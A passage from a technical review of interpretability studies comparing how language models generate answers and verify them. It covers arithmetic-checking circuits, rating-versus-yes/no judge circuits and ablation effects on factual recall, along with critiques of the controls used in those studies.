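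This does not establish that different internal processing caused the disagreements. When only one answer is right, the two answers usually contain different words, and producing different words can require different components. Comparing these pairs with pairs in which the model gave two correct answers in different words would help separate the two explanations.

### Recasting a sentence as a question

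Wording can also change how strongly a model copies an answer that is already in the prompt. *Competition of Mechanisms* studied prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) replicated this work in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* and tried replacing the second sentence with "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". The share of prompts for which GPT-2 small gave the stored answer rose from 5.0% to 49.8%.

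The second set of prompts may cover better-known facts than the first, because Dotsinski and colleagues limited it to questions that the model could answer without the false statement. The change in wording had a smaller effect on the internal scores of Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Still, a validator prompt also contains an answer that may be false, so its wording could affect how much that answer interferes with retrieval.

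### What a fair comparison needs

An experiment on verification should therefore include an *open-to-open baseline*: the same measurement made between two open prompts for the same facts. For a measure of internal similarity, the quantity of interest is

similarity of two open prompts − similarity of an open prompt and a validator prompt.

Suppose an open question and a yes/no question about the same fact overlap by 0.30. Whether this suggests separate mechanisms depends on how much two open questions about that fact overlap. If they overlap by 0.32, judging has added almost nothing to the difference, but if they overlap by 0.80, it may have added a lot.

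The same applies to patching. If a state carrying "Canberra" has no effect when moved from an open prompt to a validator prompt, the researcher should check that it does have an effect when moved to a second open prompt. The researcher should test more than one pair of open prompts, because results can differ greatly between pairs, as they did for Jang and colleagues.

The baseline cannot remove every confound, because open prompts that lead to the same word should share more of the readout regardless of how the model retrieves the fact. A yes/no question that requires no stored fact could help identify the parts that only produce the verdict.

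The ablation study by Elhelo and colleagues comes close to having such a baseline. It also found apparently separate components for different formats that all require an answer, so this separation is not unique to verification.

The circuit studies of arithmetic and of ratings each provide part of what is needed. Bertolazzi and colleagues, who also transplant a computed sum into a checking prompt, trace the calculation circuit on checking prompts cut off at the equals sign, so the wording up to that point is the same for both tasks. They use eight templates and keep the connections that recur in enough of them. This filters out some effects of wording but does not measure how much two open-ended formats differ.

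Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) include good baselines for judging in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Besides testing transfer between rating and yes/no prompts, they measure how much a circuit changes when they reword the rating instruction or use a different half of the data. In Gemma-3-12B, circuits from two halves of the same data shared 22 to 77% of their combined connections, depending on the task, so even repeating a measurement can give a low overlap. However, they test plain recall with only one cloze format, so their baselines don't show how much recall itself varies from one open prompt to another.

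## Adding two numbers and checking the sum

The most direct comparison between producing an answer and checking one comes from arithmetic. Bertolazzi and colleagues studied sums such as 5 + 8, which a model calculates instead of retrieving. All four models they tested did these sums without a mistake, so if one of them accepts 5 + 8 = 16, it does so despite being able to work out 13.

### Word problems with planted errors

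Each validator prompt asks whether a piece of reasoning contains any mistakes. It then gives a one-step word problem (Jane has 5 apples and buys 8 more) and a worked solution, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The prompt ends with "The above reasoning is", and the model's next word is its verdict, for example "valid" or "invalid".

The researchers wrote eight templates and varied the names, objects and numbers. Each problem adds two one-digit numbers whose sum has two digits. To introduce an error, the researchers replaced the sum with another number from 10 to 19, either in the equation ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples") or in the final answer ("5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples").

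They scored the models on pairs of prompts, one with an error and one without, and counted a pair as correct only if both verdicts were right. A model that always says "valid" scores 0%, and random guessing gives about 25%. When the flawed prompt had a single error, Qwen-2.5-1.5B classified about 60% of pairs correctly. Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, scored between 86% and 90%, and Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, a version specialised in mathematics, scored about 99%.

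### Finding the connections behind a verdict

Qwen-2.5-1.5B has 84,715 connections at every token position, too many to patch one at a time. To find the ones that produce the verdict, Bertolazzi and colleagues used *edge attribution patching*, which uses two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation to estimate the effect of patching each connection.

They first run the model on both prompts of a pair and record what every component outputs. They then take P, the difference between the model's scores for the two possible verdicts, and calculate how quickly P would change if the content z of a connection changed slightly. Multiplying this slope by the real difference between the runs gives

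estimated effect = |(z with the error − z without it) · ∂P/∂z|.

They rank the connections by this estimate, keep the top 100, and add 20 more at a time until the circuit alone reproduces 99 to 101% of the full model's difference in scores. The estimate assumes effects grow linearly, so it can miss a connection that matters only once its signal is strong enough.

For each template, between 100 and 900 connections were enough, less than 0.1% of the total. Most of them are in the middle layers at the position of the final answer, the number in "Jane has 13 apples", even when the error is in the equation. The network has the information to detect the error in "5 + 8 = 16" as soon as it reads the 16, but the decisive processing happens later, at the final answer.

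The circuits for the two kinds of error also overlap. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the 49 connections they share are enough to reproduce 79% of the model's behaviour on errors in the equation and 83% on errors in the final answer. One would expect this overlap if the model detected both kinds of error in the same way, as a mismatch between two written numbers.

### Heads that match written numbers

The attention heads in these circuits do respond to such a mismatch. Qwen's tokenizer splits 13 into "1" and "3". All the results lie between 10 and 19, so only the second digits can differ. In a solution without errors, head 2 in layer 12 has high attention scores between the first digits of the two numbers and between their second digits. When only one of the numbers is wrong, the score stays high for the first digits but not for the second.

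Bertolazzi and colleagues call these *consistency heads* and found them in the lower to middle layers of all four models. Other heads respond when the numbers differ. Both kinds perform a surface check, comparing two numbers in the text without using the sum of 5 and 8.

A model that relies on these heads should miss an error that appears twice, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", where the equation is wrong but the two written results agree. The researchers tested 1,000 pairs of this kind for each template. The table gives the percentage of pairs classified correctly.

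| Model | Error in the equation only | Error in the final answer only | Same error in both | Layers of the matching heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5 | 59.0 | 12.4 | 12–13 of 28 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0 | 98.5 | 3.4 | 13 of 28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7 | 86.4 | 12.3 | 4–10 of 28 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5 | 89.4 | 41.0 | 10–16 of 32 |

Three of the models did worse than random guessing on the repeated errors, which means they usually accepted them. The most striking case was the mathematical model, which checked almost perfectly when the errors were inconsistent but failed almost completely when they were consistent. Phi-3-Mini rejected at least 41% of the repeated errors, so it must use something besides the match.

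### Making the heads report a mismatch

To test whether the heads influence the verdict, Bertolazzi and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-1.5B on solutions with the same error in both places. They patched six of the matching heads, replacing each head's attention pattern with its pattern from a solution that has an error only in the equation, so its numbers disagree. The model then rejected far more of the repeated errors. After comparing this with patching six random heads, they concluded that a few matching heads can control the verdict. Patching two to six heads also improved the other models.

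The patch was stronger than anything the network does by itself, because a head's attention weights normally add up to 1 and the researchers multiplied the inserted pattern by 3.1 (and by up to 3.4 in other models). The random heads are also an imperfect control. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the matching heads are all in layers 12 and 13, while the random ones are in layers 1, 4, 9, 10, 11 and 27. Using other heads from layers 12 and 13 as the control would have shown whether the effect comes from these particular heads or from any strong disturbance at that depth.

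Even with better controls, this experiment could not show that the patched model checks the sum. The inserted pattern signals that two numbers differ when they are the same, and this false signal leads the model to the right verdict. The same patch would presumably also make it reject the correct solution "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples".

### The sum appears after the check

Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked for the circuit that does the addition. They cut the validator prompts off at the equals sign, so the model had to supply the result, and repeated the search. In all four models, the connections they found were mostly in the higher layers.

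Because tokens cannot attend to later ones, the model processes "5 + 8 =" in the same way whether it then has to write the sum or judge a completed solution. The validator prompt does make the model calculate the sum, and the remaining question is whether the verdict depends on that calculation.

To find out when the sum becomes available, the researchers trained linear probes on solutions with repeated errors. For each layer and position, they used 4,000 internal states for training and another 800 for testing. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a probe could read the correct sum only in the higher layers, well after the matching heads in layers 12 and 13. A head in layer 12 can read only the states that enter that layer, so it cannot use a result that the network completes around layer 20. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that this order explains why the models miss errors in sums they can do.

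Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, found the same late appearance in Gemma 2 2B on three-digit additions such as 327 + 471. At the equals sign, their better probes identified the first digit of the correct sum with over 90% accuracy, but only in the deeper layers. They did not reach that accuracy at layer 5, even though other probes could read the digits of the two numbers there with 88 to 100% accuracy, which suggests that the probes were not doing the addition themselves. Gemma got half of the additions wrong, so the probes' accuracy implies that its late layers carry information about the correct digit even when it writes another one. Sun and colleagues caution that this information may be partial and noisy.

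Their results also show that the wrong probe can give a misleading result. A probe that assumed digits lie along a straight line failed at every layer, while one that assumed they lie on a circle worked well. Bertolazzi and colleagues' linear probes succeeded in the higher layers, but they could have missed the sum in earlier layers if it was encoded differently there.

The model may also form the sum gradually. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that the internal estimate of a result moves closer to the right value from layer to layer. A rough estimate could therefore exist by the time the heads compare the written numbers. If the check used that estimate, a model should catch the error in 5 + 8 = 19 more often than in 5 + 8 = 14.

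The four models only partly fit the layer-order explanation. Probes could already read the sum moderately well in the middle layers of both Phi-3-Mini, which caught the most repeated errors, and Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, which caught the fewest. Evidently, a model may not use the sum even when its middle layers contain it.

Models could still check the sum properly even though they compute it in late layers. The verdict forms at the last token of the prompt, and attention heads in the highest layers could attend from there to the finished sum and compare it with the written result. Only a few layers would be left for this, but nothing in the architecture prevents it. The models may never have learned to do it, perhaps because comparing written numbers was usually good enough in training. The order of the layers makes a proper check harder, but it probably isn't the whole cause of the failure.

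### Moving the computed sum to an earlier layer

If the model computes the sum too late to use it in the check, supplying the sum in an earlier layer should help. Bertolazzi and colleagues took the layer 22 residual stream at the first digit of the equation's result and added it to the layer 1 residual stream at the second digit.

In "5 + 8 = 16", the first of these positions is the "1", where the network predicts the next digit. By layer 22, its state there should favour the correct digit, 3. The second position is the "6". The transplant therefore puts the network's predicted digit alongside the digit in the equation before the matching heads act. The network cannot do this in a single run because information passes only from lower layers to higher ones.

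The transplant raised Qwen-2.5-1.5B's accuracy on repeated errors by about 81 percentage points, from 12% to roughly 93%. The researchers did not retrain the model or give it the sum, since the added state came from its own calculation. The rest of the network can evidently output "invalid" when the computed digit differs from the written one. Without the transplant, the model still answers "valid" even though the same state is present in layer 22, so the validator does not use the computed sum by default.

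This may be because the matching heads now find a 3 in the equation and a 6 in the final answer. But if the 3 had replaced the 6 in the equation, "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples" would have looked consistent, and the model would have stopped detecting that error. Its accuracy on errors in the equation alone did not fall much, so the model probably keeps both digits readable.

The paper does not specify whether the researchers also made the transplant in each pair's error-free prompt. If they didn't, a state that merely pushed the model towards "invalid" would have raised the score too. Transplanting the state from a different sum would be a stricter test. If the model compares the inserted digit with the written one, a 6 taken from "7 + 9 = 1" should make it accept 5 + 8 = 16.

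Similar transplants greatly improved Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini but only modestly improved Llama-3.2-3B. Bertolazzi and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of their method. Another reason may be that Llama does not split numbers into digits, so it has no first digit from which to predict the second.

### How well a circuit explains mistakes

A circuit can reproduce a model's average behaviour and still leave out the causes of its mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured how often circuits make the same choice as the full model, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. In one task, a sentence names two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and GPT-2 small has to supply the recipient's name. Earlier researchers had worked out a well-known circuit for this task by hand. It scored 0.956 for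 faithfulness, where 1 matches the full model's average preference for the right name, but it reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors.

Components left out of the circuit accounted for many of the remaining errors. On a new set of prompts, adding 63 combinations of an attention head and a token position to the circuit raised the share of errors it reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on the prompts that GPT-2 got right fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%.

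This concern applies to the arithmetic circuits, because Bertolazzi and colleagues traced them only on pairs that the models had classified correctly, and they too measured faithfulness as an average. In their favour, they used the circuit to predict a new kind of error, which all four models made. But the matching heads don't explain other mistakes. Qwen-2.5-1.5B misjudged about 40% of the pairs with a single error, even though the two written numbers in those pairs disagreed.

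### Other operations and written reasoning

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) found heads with a related function in a model that reasons at length (*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*). They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a number game, using the method DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. The player combines numbers such as 20, 14 and 40, using any of the four basic operations, to reach a target such as 28. The model writes out one attempt after another and marks each as a failure, "(not 28)", or a success, "(this works)".

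When an attempt succeeded, 33 of the model's 576 attention heads directed at least a tenth of their attention to the target number in the prompt. All but one were at or below layer 22 of 36. Disabling as few as three of them stopped the model from identifying its own successes. Other neurons, mostly in later layers, promote words such as "success" or "failed". Turning off the success-linked ones lowered the model's confidence, but it still wrote "this works". In this task, the comparison with the target seems to take place mostly in the first half of the network, and the later neurons help turn the result into words.

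Lee and colleagues found similar components in the base model before this training and in a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, which suggests that matching numbers is not limited to very small models. They also note that turning off other sets of heads can disable the check, so the three heads are critical but not the full circuit.

Comparing written numbers is the right check in this game because the target is known to be correct and the model has written down its result before it compares anything. But this check does not cover the calculation itself. If the model wrote 40 + 14 − 20 = 28 when the answer is 34, the heads would still match the 28 to the target, and the attempt would presumably pass.

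A model can also get around the order of its layers by writing out its result. Once it writes "13", that number becomes part of its input, and the lowest layers can read it at every later position. This has the same effect as the transplant, without intervening on the model. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) describes a case in which Gemini 3 Flash received a partial solution with an arithmetic error. The model called the wrong amount a typo and calculated that $7 less than $40 is $33. In effect, it turned part of the validation task into a generation task, then compared the two numbers. The same paper reports that some other models continue despite such contradictions, so being able to write does not guarantee that a model will recalculate.

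Sun and colleagues used probes to prompt Gemma to recalculate. They applied probes trained on plain additions to the steps of Gemma's written solutions, where the probes could still tell right steps from wrong ones with over 80% accuracy. They then had the model redo the steps that the probes flagged. This made none of the right steps wrong, but it corrected at most 11% of the wrong ones, so detecting an error often didn't lead to a correction.

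*AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, add long numbers poorly. One common mistake is to shift one number relative to the other, which the paper relates to how tokenizers group digits. A model that checks a sum by adding the same tokens again could easily repeat the shift and confirm its wrong answer. A validator that shares the generator's calculation would therefore be less useful for long sums, even if it compared the results perfectly.

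### From sums to capitals

Arithmetic is more like factual recall than it first appears. Ignoring order, only 25 pairs of single digits have a two-digit sum, few enough for a model to have memorised them all. The late layers may therefore look up 13 much as they would look up Canberra. However, none of the experiments test whether the models calculate these sums or remember them, and the network might handle stored facts about countries in other layers.

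A bigger difference is that Bertolazzi and colleagues' solutions state the result twice. "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" contains only one candidate answer, so number-matching heads have no equivalent there. Asking the models to judge "5 + 8 = 16" without the sentence about Jane would be a closer parallel. With no second result to compare, they might use the computed sum, or they might guess.

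The transplant could be adapted to facts if the prompt lets the model retrieve the answer before it reads the candidate. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney. True or false?", the model should be ready to produce "Canberra" at "is". A researcher could add the late-layer state at "is" to an early layer at "Sydney". If the model then rejected Sydney more often, and a state from a sentence about another country did not have the same effect, that would show the validator can use a retrieved capital as Qwen used a computed sum.

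## Ratings, yes/no verdicts and fill-in-the-blank recall inside five models

In the arithmetic experiments, Qwen worked out the right sum but didn't use it to judge the solution. Feldhus and colleagues studied tasks closer to factual knowledge, tracing how five open models rate a text from 1 to 5 and answer a yes/no question about it. Both are validator prompts, so comparing them alone can't show how a model produces an answer. The researchers also disabled the parts of each model that the two formats share, then tested whether the models could still complete factual sentences and judge factual claims.

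### The same item in two formats

The models are Gemma-3 12B and 27B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and Llama-3.1-8B. They judged whether a sentence is grammatical, whether one statement follows from another, whether two sentences mean the same thing, whether a reply is helpful and whether a review is positive.

For grammar, the rating prompt contains a sentence and the question "On a scale of 1 to 5, how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" The other prompt contains the same sentence and a yes/no question about whether it is acceptable. Four of the tasks have such a yes/no version. When judging whether one statement follows from another, the model instead labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. In nearly all these tasks, the model can judge the text without recalling a fact such as the capital of Australia.

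Feldhus and colleagues give an example of inconsistency in which Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two sentences about a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The example is fairly weak, because the model could have judged the sentences the same way both times if it says "Yes" only to pairs it would rate above 3. This is like the 50% cutoff that made a model reject its own answer of Sydney.

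### Finding the connections that change a rating

To find the parts that matter, the researchers paired items that deserve opposite ratings, such as a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence with the same number of tokens. They summarise the model's output as

expected rating = Σ r · P(r),

where P(r) is the probability of rating r. If the model gives 4 and 5 a probability of 50% each, the expected rating is 4.5. They then estimate each connection's effect on the expected rating with the same gradient shortcut that Bertolazzi and colleagues used for sums. This version also covers connections between different token positions, which a model needs when it compares words that are far apart. The grammar task in Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidate connections, and the main analyses keep the 200 with the largest effects.

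To check these circuits, the researchers ran the model on one item of a pair and replaced the values of the selected connections with those from the other item. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, 200 or fewer connections reproduced nearly all of the difference in expected rating. Random connections had almost no effect. The method failed for helpfulness and reviews in Gemma-3-12B, and worked only partly or slowly for two tasks in Llama.

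### What the two formats share

Feldhus and colleagues traced one circuit for ratings and another for verdicts on the same items. They call the part shared by both circuits the *latent evaluator* and the parts found in only one the *task formatters*. Of the 17 attention heads in the two circuits for grammar in Gemma-3-12B, three are in both, nine are only in the rating circuit and five are only in the verdict circuit.

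The term "evaluator" is stronger than the definition supports, since any two prompts about the same sentence share some computation. The three shared heads are in the last three layers of Gemma-3-12B. The researchers describe these heads as passing a signal from the end of the instruction to the position where the answer will appear, which sounds more like readout than evaluation. If the shared part does evaluate the sentence, its MLPs in earlier layers are better candidates than these heads.

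There is some evidence that the shared part carries a judgment. The researchers calculated the average difference between its states for good and bad items in one task, then added this difference while the model worked on another task. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding a difference taken from grammar ratings raised the average rating for logical consistency from 2.75 to 4.94. In a test on Gemma-3-12B, adding the calculated difference raised similarity ratings from 3.44 to 4.61, while ten sets of random vectors of the same length all lowered them to 2.21 or less.

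Both tasks in these tests use ratings, however, so the added difference could mean either "this text is good" or "answer with a high number". Telling these apart requires moving the difference between tasks with different answer formats.

### Copying a rating into a yes/no question

The researchers recorded the states of the shared components while a model rated a good item above 4. They then copied these states into the same model while it answered the yes/no question about a bad item, which it would normally answer "No". If the shared components carry the judgment, the answer should change to "Yes" (or to "entailment" in the task with three labels).

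The table gives the percentage of answers that changed. An asterisk marks results from 26 pairs or fewer.

| Model | Helpfulness | Similarity | Entailment | Reviews | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 66.4 | 100.0* |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 41.2 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 31.2 | 91.7* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.2* | – | 4.2 | 0.0 | 25.0* |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.7* | 50.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 14.9 |
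| Gemma-3-27B | 5.3* | 96.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the transfer changed at least 99% of the answers on three tasks that had a reasonable number of pairs. On helpfulness, it raised the average probability of "Yes" from 1.6% to 96.9%. In the other four models, it changed more than half of the answers in only two of 19 cases.

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that a model forms a stable judgment, which a fragile readout then turns into a number or a word. On this view, the judgment was also present in the failed transfers, but the readout could not use it in that form. They acknowledge that the copied pattern may instead be specific to ratings, in which case the two formats would already differ before the readout.

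The researchers attribute the poor results on entailment to the copied judgment spreading over three competing labels. But in Gemma-3-27B the average probability of "entailment" was 8.0% both before and after the transfer, so none of the signal seems to have reached that label. Competition among three labels also can't explain why the same model failed on reviews, where it chose only between "Yes" and "No". For such tasks, they suggest that the readout becomes more selective in larger models, which describes the failure without explaining it.

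The transfer from verdicts to ratings gives more reason to doubt that the formats share a judgment. The researchers copied states from a confident "Yes" into prompts where the model would otherwise give a rating below 4. The expected rating rose for most pairs in 17 of 24 cases, but usually only slightly. In Qwen2.5-7B, where the transfer from ratings to verdicts worked well, no more than 6.4% of ratings rose to 4 or 5 on any task.

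Feldhus and colleagues again expect this result because five possible ratings compete. But if the copied signal had spread the probability evenly over the five ratings, the expected rating would have been 3. In Qwen2.5-7B it was below 2 on all five tasks, and on grammar it fell from 2.29 to 1.65. Llama did better on helpfulness, where the expected rating rose from 2.26 to 3.33 and 58% of ratings were 4 or 5.

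Adding an average difference in states, instead of copying whole states, also failed between formats. In Gemma-3-27B, a difference taken from yes/no prompts about similarity left the average similarity rating at about 3.7, and in Qwen2.5-7B it lowered the rating from 2.86 to 2.08. Yet these models' ratings responded strongly to a difference taken from another rating task. So the readout can use a signal in the right form, but the yes/no prompts apparently don't supply one. Mismatched positions may explain some of the failure, because the method matches positions by counting back from the end of each prompt, and the prompts are worded differently.

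These results favour the explanation that the pattern is at least partly specific to the format. The best evidence for a judgment shared across formats is the transfer from ratings to verdicts in Qwen2.5-7B, but that experiment lacks an important control. The prompt that supplies the states differs from the prompt that receives them in both item and format. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the choice of prompts to compare determines which information is changed. Using states from badly rated items would separate the effects of item and format, but the transfer study reports no such test. If those states also changed "No" to "Yes", the transfer would show only that states from a rating prompt disturb a yes/no answer.

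The experiment also leaves out items on which a model's rating and verdict disagree, which are the cases it is meant to explain. It copies a judgment from a good item to a bad one, when the model has judged both as expected. Showing that inconsistency arises at readout would require testing whether the shared part is in the same state when the model rates one of the omitted items as when it gives a verdict on it.

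There is better evidence that readout can lose information within a single format. For sentence similarity, Llama's most likely rating correlated at 0.707 with human ratings. The expected rating, which uses all the output probabilities, reached 0.768, and a direction in the state of one attention head reached 0.815. For reviews, though, the expected rating did better than the attention-head measure in all five models.

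Intervening along such a direction can change a model's output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that patching a single dimension can make a model name the wrong city for a landmark by activating an otherwise dormant pathway.

### Recall and claim checking after the shared part is disabled

The appendix on factual knowledge is more relevant to whether models judge facts with the same retrieval they use to produce them. Feldhus and colleagues combined the shared parts for grammar, entailment and similarity, set the output of the resulting components to zero, and then tested the models on two kinds of factual prompt.

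The models answered two kinds of prompt. The first was a cloze prompt, a sentence with the answer left blank at the end, such as "The capital of X is". The 300 cloze prompts came from PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying popularity, and the model had to rank the first token of the right answer above every other token. The second kind came from CREAK, a set of claims that combine common sense with knowledge about particular people, places and things. The model said whether each claim was true or false.

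As a control, the researchers disabled the same number of heads and MLPs, chosen at random from the rest of the network, and averaged the results over three trials. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Disabled | Recall before | Recall after | Recall, random control | Claims before | Claims after | Claims, random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 head, 9 MLPs | 44.7 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 48.0 |
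| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 MLPs | 62.7 | 5.7 | 11.5 | 78.5 | 47.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 heads, 4 MLPs | 60.3 | 49.7 | 62.9 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 MLPs | 62.3 | 54.0 | 53.9 | 87.0 | 81.0 | 74.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 MLPs | 59.3 | 46.3 | 62.3 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 81.0 |

Disabling the shared part lowered recall by 10.6 points in Gemma-3-12B and 13.0 points in Gemma-3-27B. Disabling random components did not lower recall in either model, so the loss is specific to the shared part. Some of the components these models use to judge a text evidently also help them recall facts.

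In Gemma-3-12B, disabling only the three heads left recall at 60.0%, so the MLPs are probably responsible for the loss. That fits the early finding of Meng and colleagues that MLPs are important for storing facts. Disabling the heads did lower accuracy on multiple-choice questions about clinical knowledge from 79% to 63%, although the model still recalled facts and judged claims about as well as before. The heads are in the last three layers, so they may help the model choose among listed options at readout.

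In the Qwen and Llama models, disabling the shared part never damaged recall clearly more than the random control did. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that recall does not pass through the shared part in these models, but this doesn't follow, because the control itself left little recall to lose. In Qwen2.5-7B, disabling the shared part cut recall from 44.7% to 4.7%, while the control left only 3.4%. Even if every fact had depended on the shared part, disabling it could have lowered recall at most 3.4 points below the control. The comparison has the same problem in Llama, where the control left 11.5% and varied widely between trials.

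The controls may be so destructive because the researchers drew them from all depths of the network. Nine random MLPs will often include some from the early layers, which Geva and colleagues found supply much of the information about a subject. A fairer control would disable random components at the same depths as the ones being tested.

Setting outputs to zero can also do damage of its own, because components rarely output zero and the change can put a network into a state it never normally reaches (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*). Replacing each output with one from another prompt would avoid much of this problem.

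### Could the models judge facts they could no longer recall?

Feldhus and colleagues report the recall and claim results separately and do not make the comparison drawn here. The contrast is most striking in Qwen2.5-7B, which lost about nine tenths of its recall but still judged claims as well as before.

Guessing can't account for this. By the same reasoning as for the verdicts in Davidson and colleagues' study, the share of claims that a model knows and doesn't guess is

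k = 2 · accuracy − 1.

For Qwen2.5-7B, k was 0.63 before the intervention and 0.68 afterwards. Disabling random components instead reduced claim accuracy to 48.0%, about chance. This rules out the explanation that the model kept its accuracy because claims are easy to judge with any ten components missing.

This counts against a simple retrieve-and-compare account. If a model had to retrieve an answer before judging a claim, and the intervention had destroyed that retrieval, its verdicts should have become much worse. Llama lost both abilities, but it also lost them when the researchers disabled random components. Its result may therefore reflect general damage and is not good evidence that the two abilities share a retrieval process.

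The comparison is cleaner in the Gemma models, though the effect is smaller, because the random controls did them little harm. Gemma-3-12B kept 82% of its recall. If k, the share of claims it knew, had fallen in the same proportion, it would have gone from 0.61 to 0.50, and claim accuracy would have gone from 80.5% to about 75%, but accuracy was 79.5%. For Gemma-3-27B, the same calculation also gives about 75%, but accuracy stayed at 82.5%. These differences are small enough that chance could explain part of them.

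The comparison is seriously confounded because PopQA and CREAK test different facts, and the facts behind the CREAK claims may be better known or stored in more places. A model may also be able to reject some claims as implausible without knowing the relevant fact. It could then still judge claims by association or surface features when recall fails.

Recall scoring is also much stricter, because the right answer has to rank first. In the one-store account of the Hoibalbali experiments, weakening a stored association can make the generator fail while the validator still accepts the answer. So Qwen2.5-7B could have used the same weakened store for both tasks.

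The intervention might also have damaged the model's ability to turn a retrieved name into a token while leaving retrieval itself intact. A model that can no longer output "Canberra" may still be able to output "true" or "false". The study lacks an open-to-open baseline.

Even the cloze score can reflect guesses as well as stored facts. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, note that a model could complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because her name sounds Swedish. They found that such guesses depend on late MLPs at the last token, whereas exact recall depends more on MLPs in the middle layers. An intervention that lowers the cloze score could therefore have removed either guessing or recall.

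Turning the PopQA facts into true-or-false claims would remove the most important confound. Each fact would need a true version and a plausible false one, so that the model could not rely on the style of the claim. The researchers could also check how highly the disabled model still ranks the right answer to each cloze prompt. If Qwen2.5-7B could judge these same facts after the right answers had fallen far down its ranking, it would be much harder to argue that its verdicts depend on the retrieval it uses to produce open answers.

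### A shared component may not be a necessary one

Feldhus and colleagues also traced a circuit for judging CREAK claims and measured how much of the latent evaluator it contained. It contained 71 to 92% in Gemma-3-12B, depending on the number of examples and connections, and 36 to 64% in Qwen2.5-7B. Random sets of the same size would contain about 5%. The researchers take the difference between the two models as evidence that factual knowledge and judgment are more entangled in Gemma-3-12B.

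But disabling the evaluator in Gemma-3-12B lowered its accuracy on those claims by only one point. Other components may have compensated, so a component can belong to a task's circuit without being necessary for it.

However, the two measurements may not cover the same components. The percentages for Gemma-3-12B are consistent with an evaluator of 17 or 37 components, depending on how many connections the researchers kept, but the ablation disabled only seven. Disabling the whole evaluator might have harmed the verdicts more.

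In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) show that circuits for quite different tasks can overlap heavily. They studied addition, logic, science questions and three other tasks in five models, using 1,000 examples of each task. For each example, they picked the 10% of attention heads and MLPs with the largest estimated effects. They defined a task's circuit as the components picked in at least half of its examples.

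They then set each circuit to zero and tested the model on all six tasks. To measure how specific a circuit is to its task, they calculated

specificity gap = accuracy lost when the task's own circuit is disabled − average accuracy lost when another task's circuit is disabled.

The average gap was only 0.7 percentage points with one tracing method and 5.4 with another. Disabling the circuit for science questions, for instance, could harm addition nearly as much as disabling the circuit for addition. Most of these circuits passed the usual test of necessity, because disabling them did more damage than disabling random components, but that test can't distinguish components needed for one task from those needed for every task.

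In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. The latent evaluators also consist mainly of MLPs, and in three of the five models they contain no attention heads, so the evaluators may include general-purpose parts. But they can't consist only of parts that every task needs, because Qwen2.5-7B could still judge claims without its evaluator.

When Li and Subramani traced individual MLP neurons instead of whole MLPs, the specificity gaps rose to 29.4 and 26.8 points. But a task's circuit then covered only about 4% of the neurons that mattered in a typical example. So the same two tasks can look similar or separate depending on whether one compares whole MLPs or individual neurons.

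The measured overlap between circuits also depends on the tracing method. Li and Subramani found an average overlap of 0.56 between different tasks traced with the same method, but only 0.23 when they traced the same task with two methods, where 1 means identical circuits. Feldhus and colleagues found better agreement between two closely related methods, with an average overlap of about 0.42 for connections. A third method, which tests each connection with a separate run, shared only 2 to 3% of connections with their main method. They compared it on only ten pairs of items because it takes so much computation.

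Overlap between connections is a stricter measure than overlap between components. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), circuits for different tasks often shared only 5 to 15% of their combined connections. The rating circuits for different tasks in Gemma-3-12B shared 16 to 42%, which suggests they have more in common than circuits for two arbitrary tasks do. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and circuit sizes.

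A more direct test is to run one task using only the circuit for another. The results can contradict what the overlap suggests. In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), the circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting items in a sequence overlapped more than most pairs of circuits did, but they performed worse on other tasks than the remaining circuits did. By contrast, Hanna and colleagues found in a study of ten tasks that circuits for tasks such as grammar overlapped little, yet performed one another's tasks better than they performed tasks involving reasoning or world knowledge.

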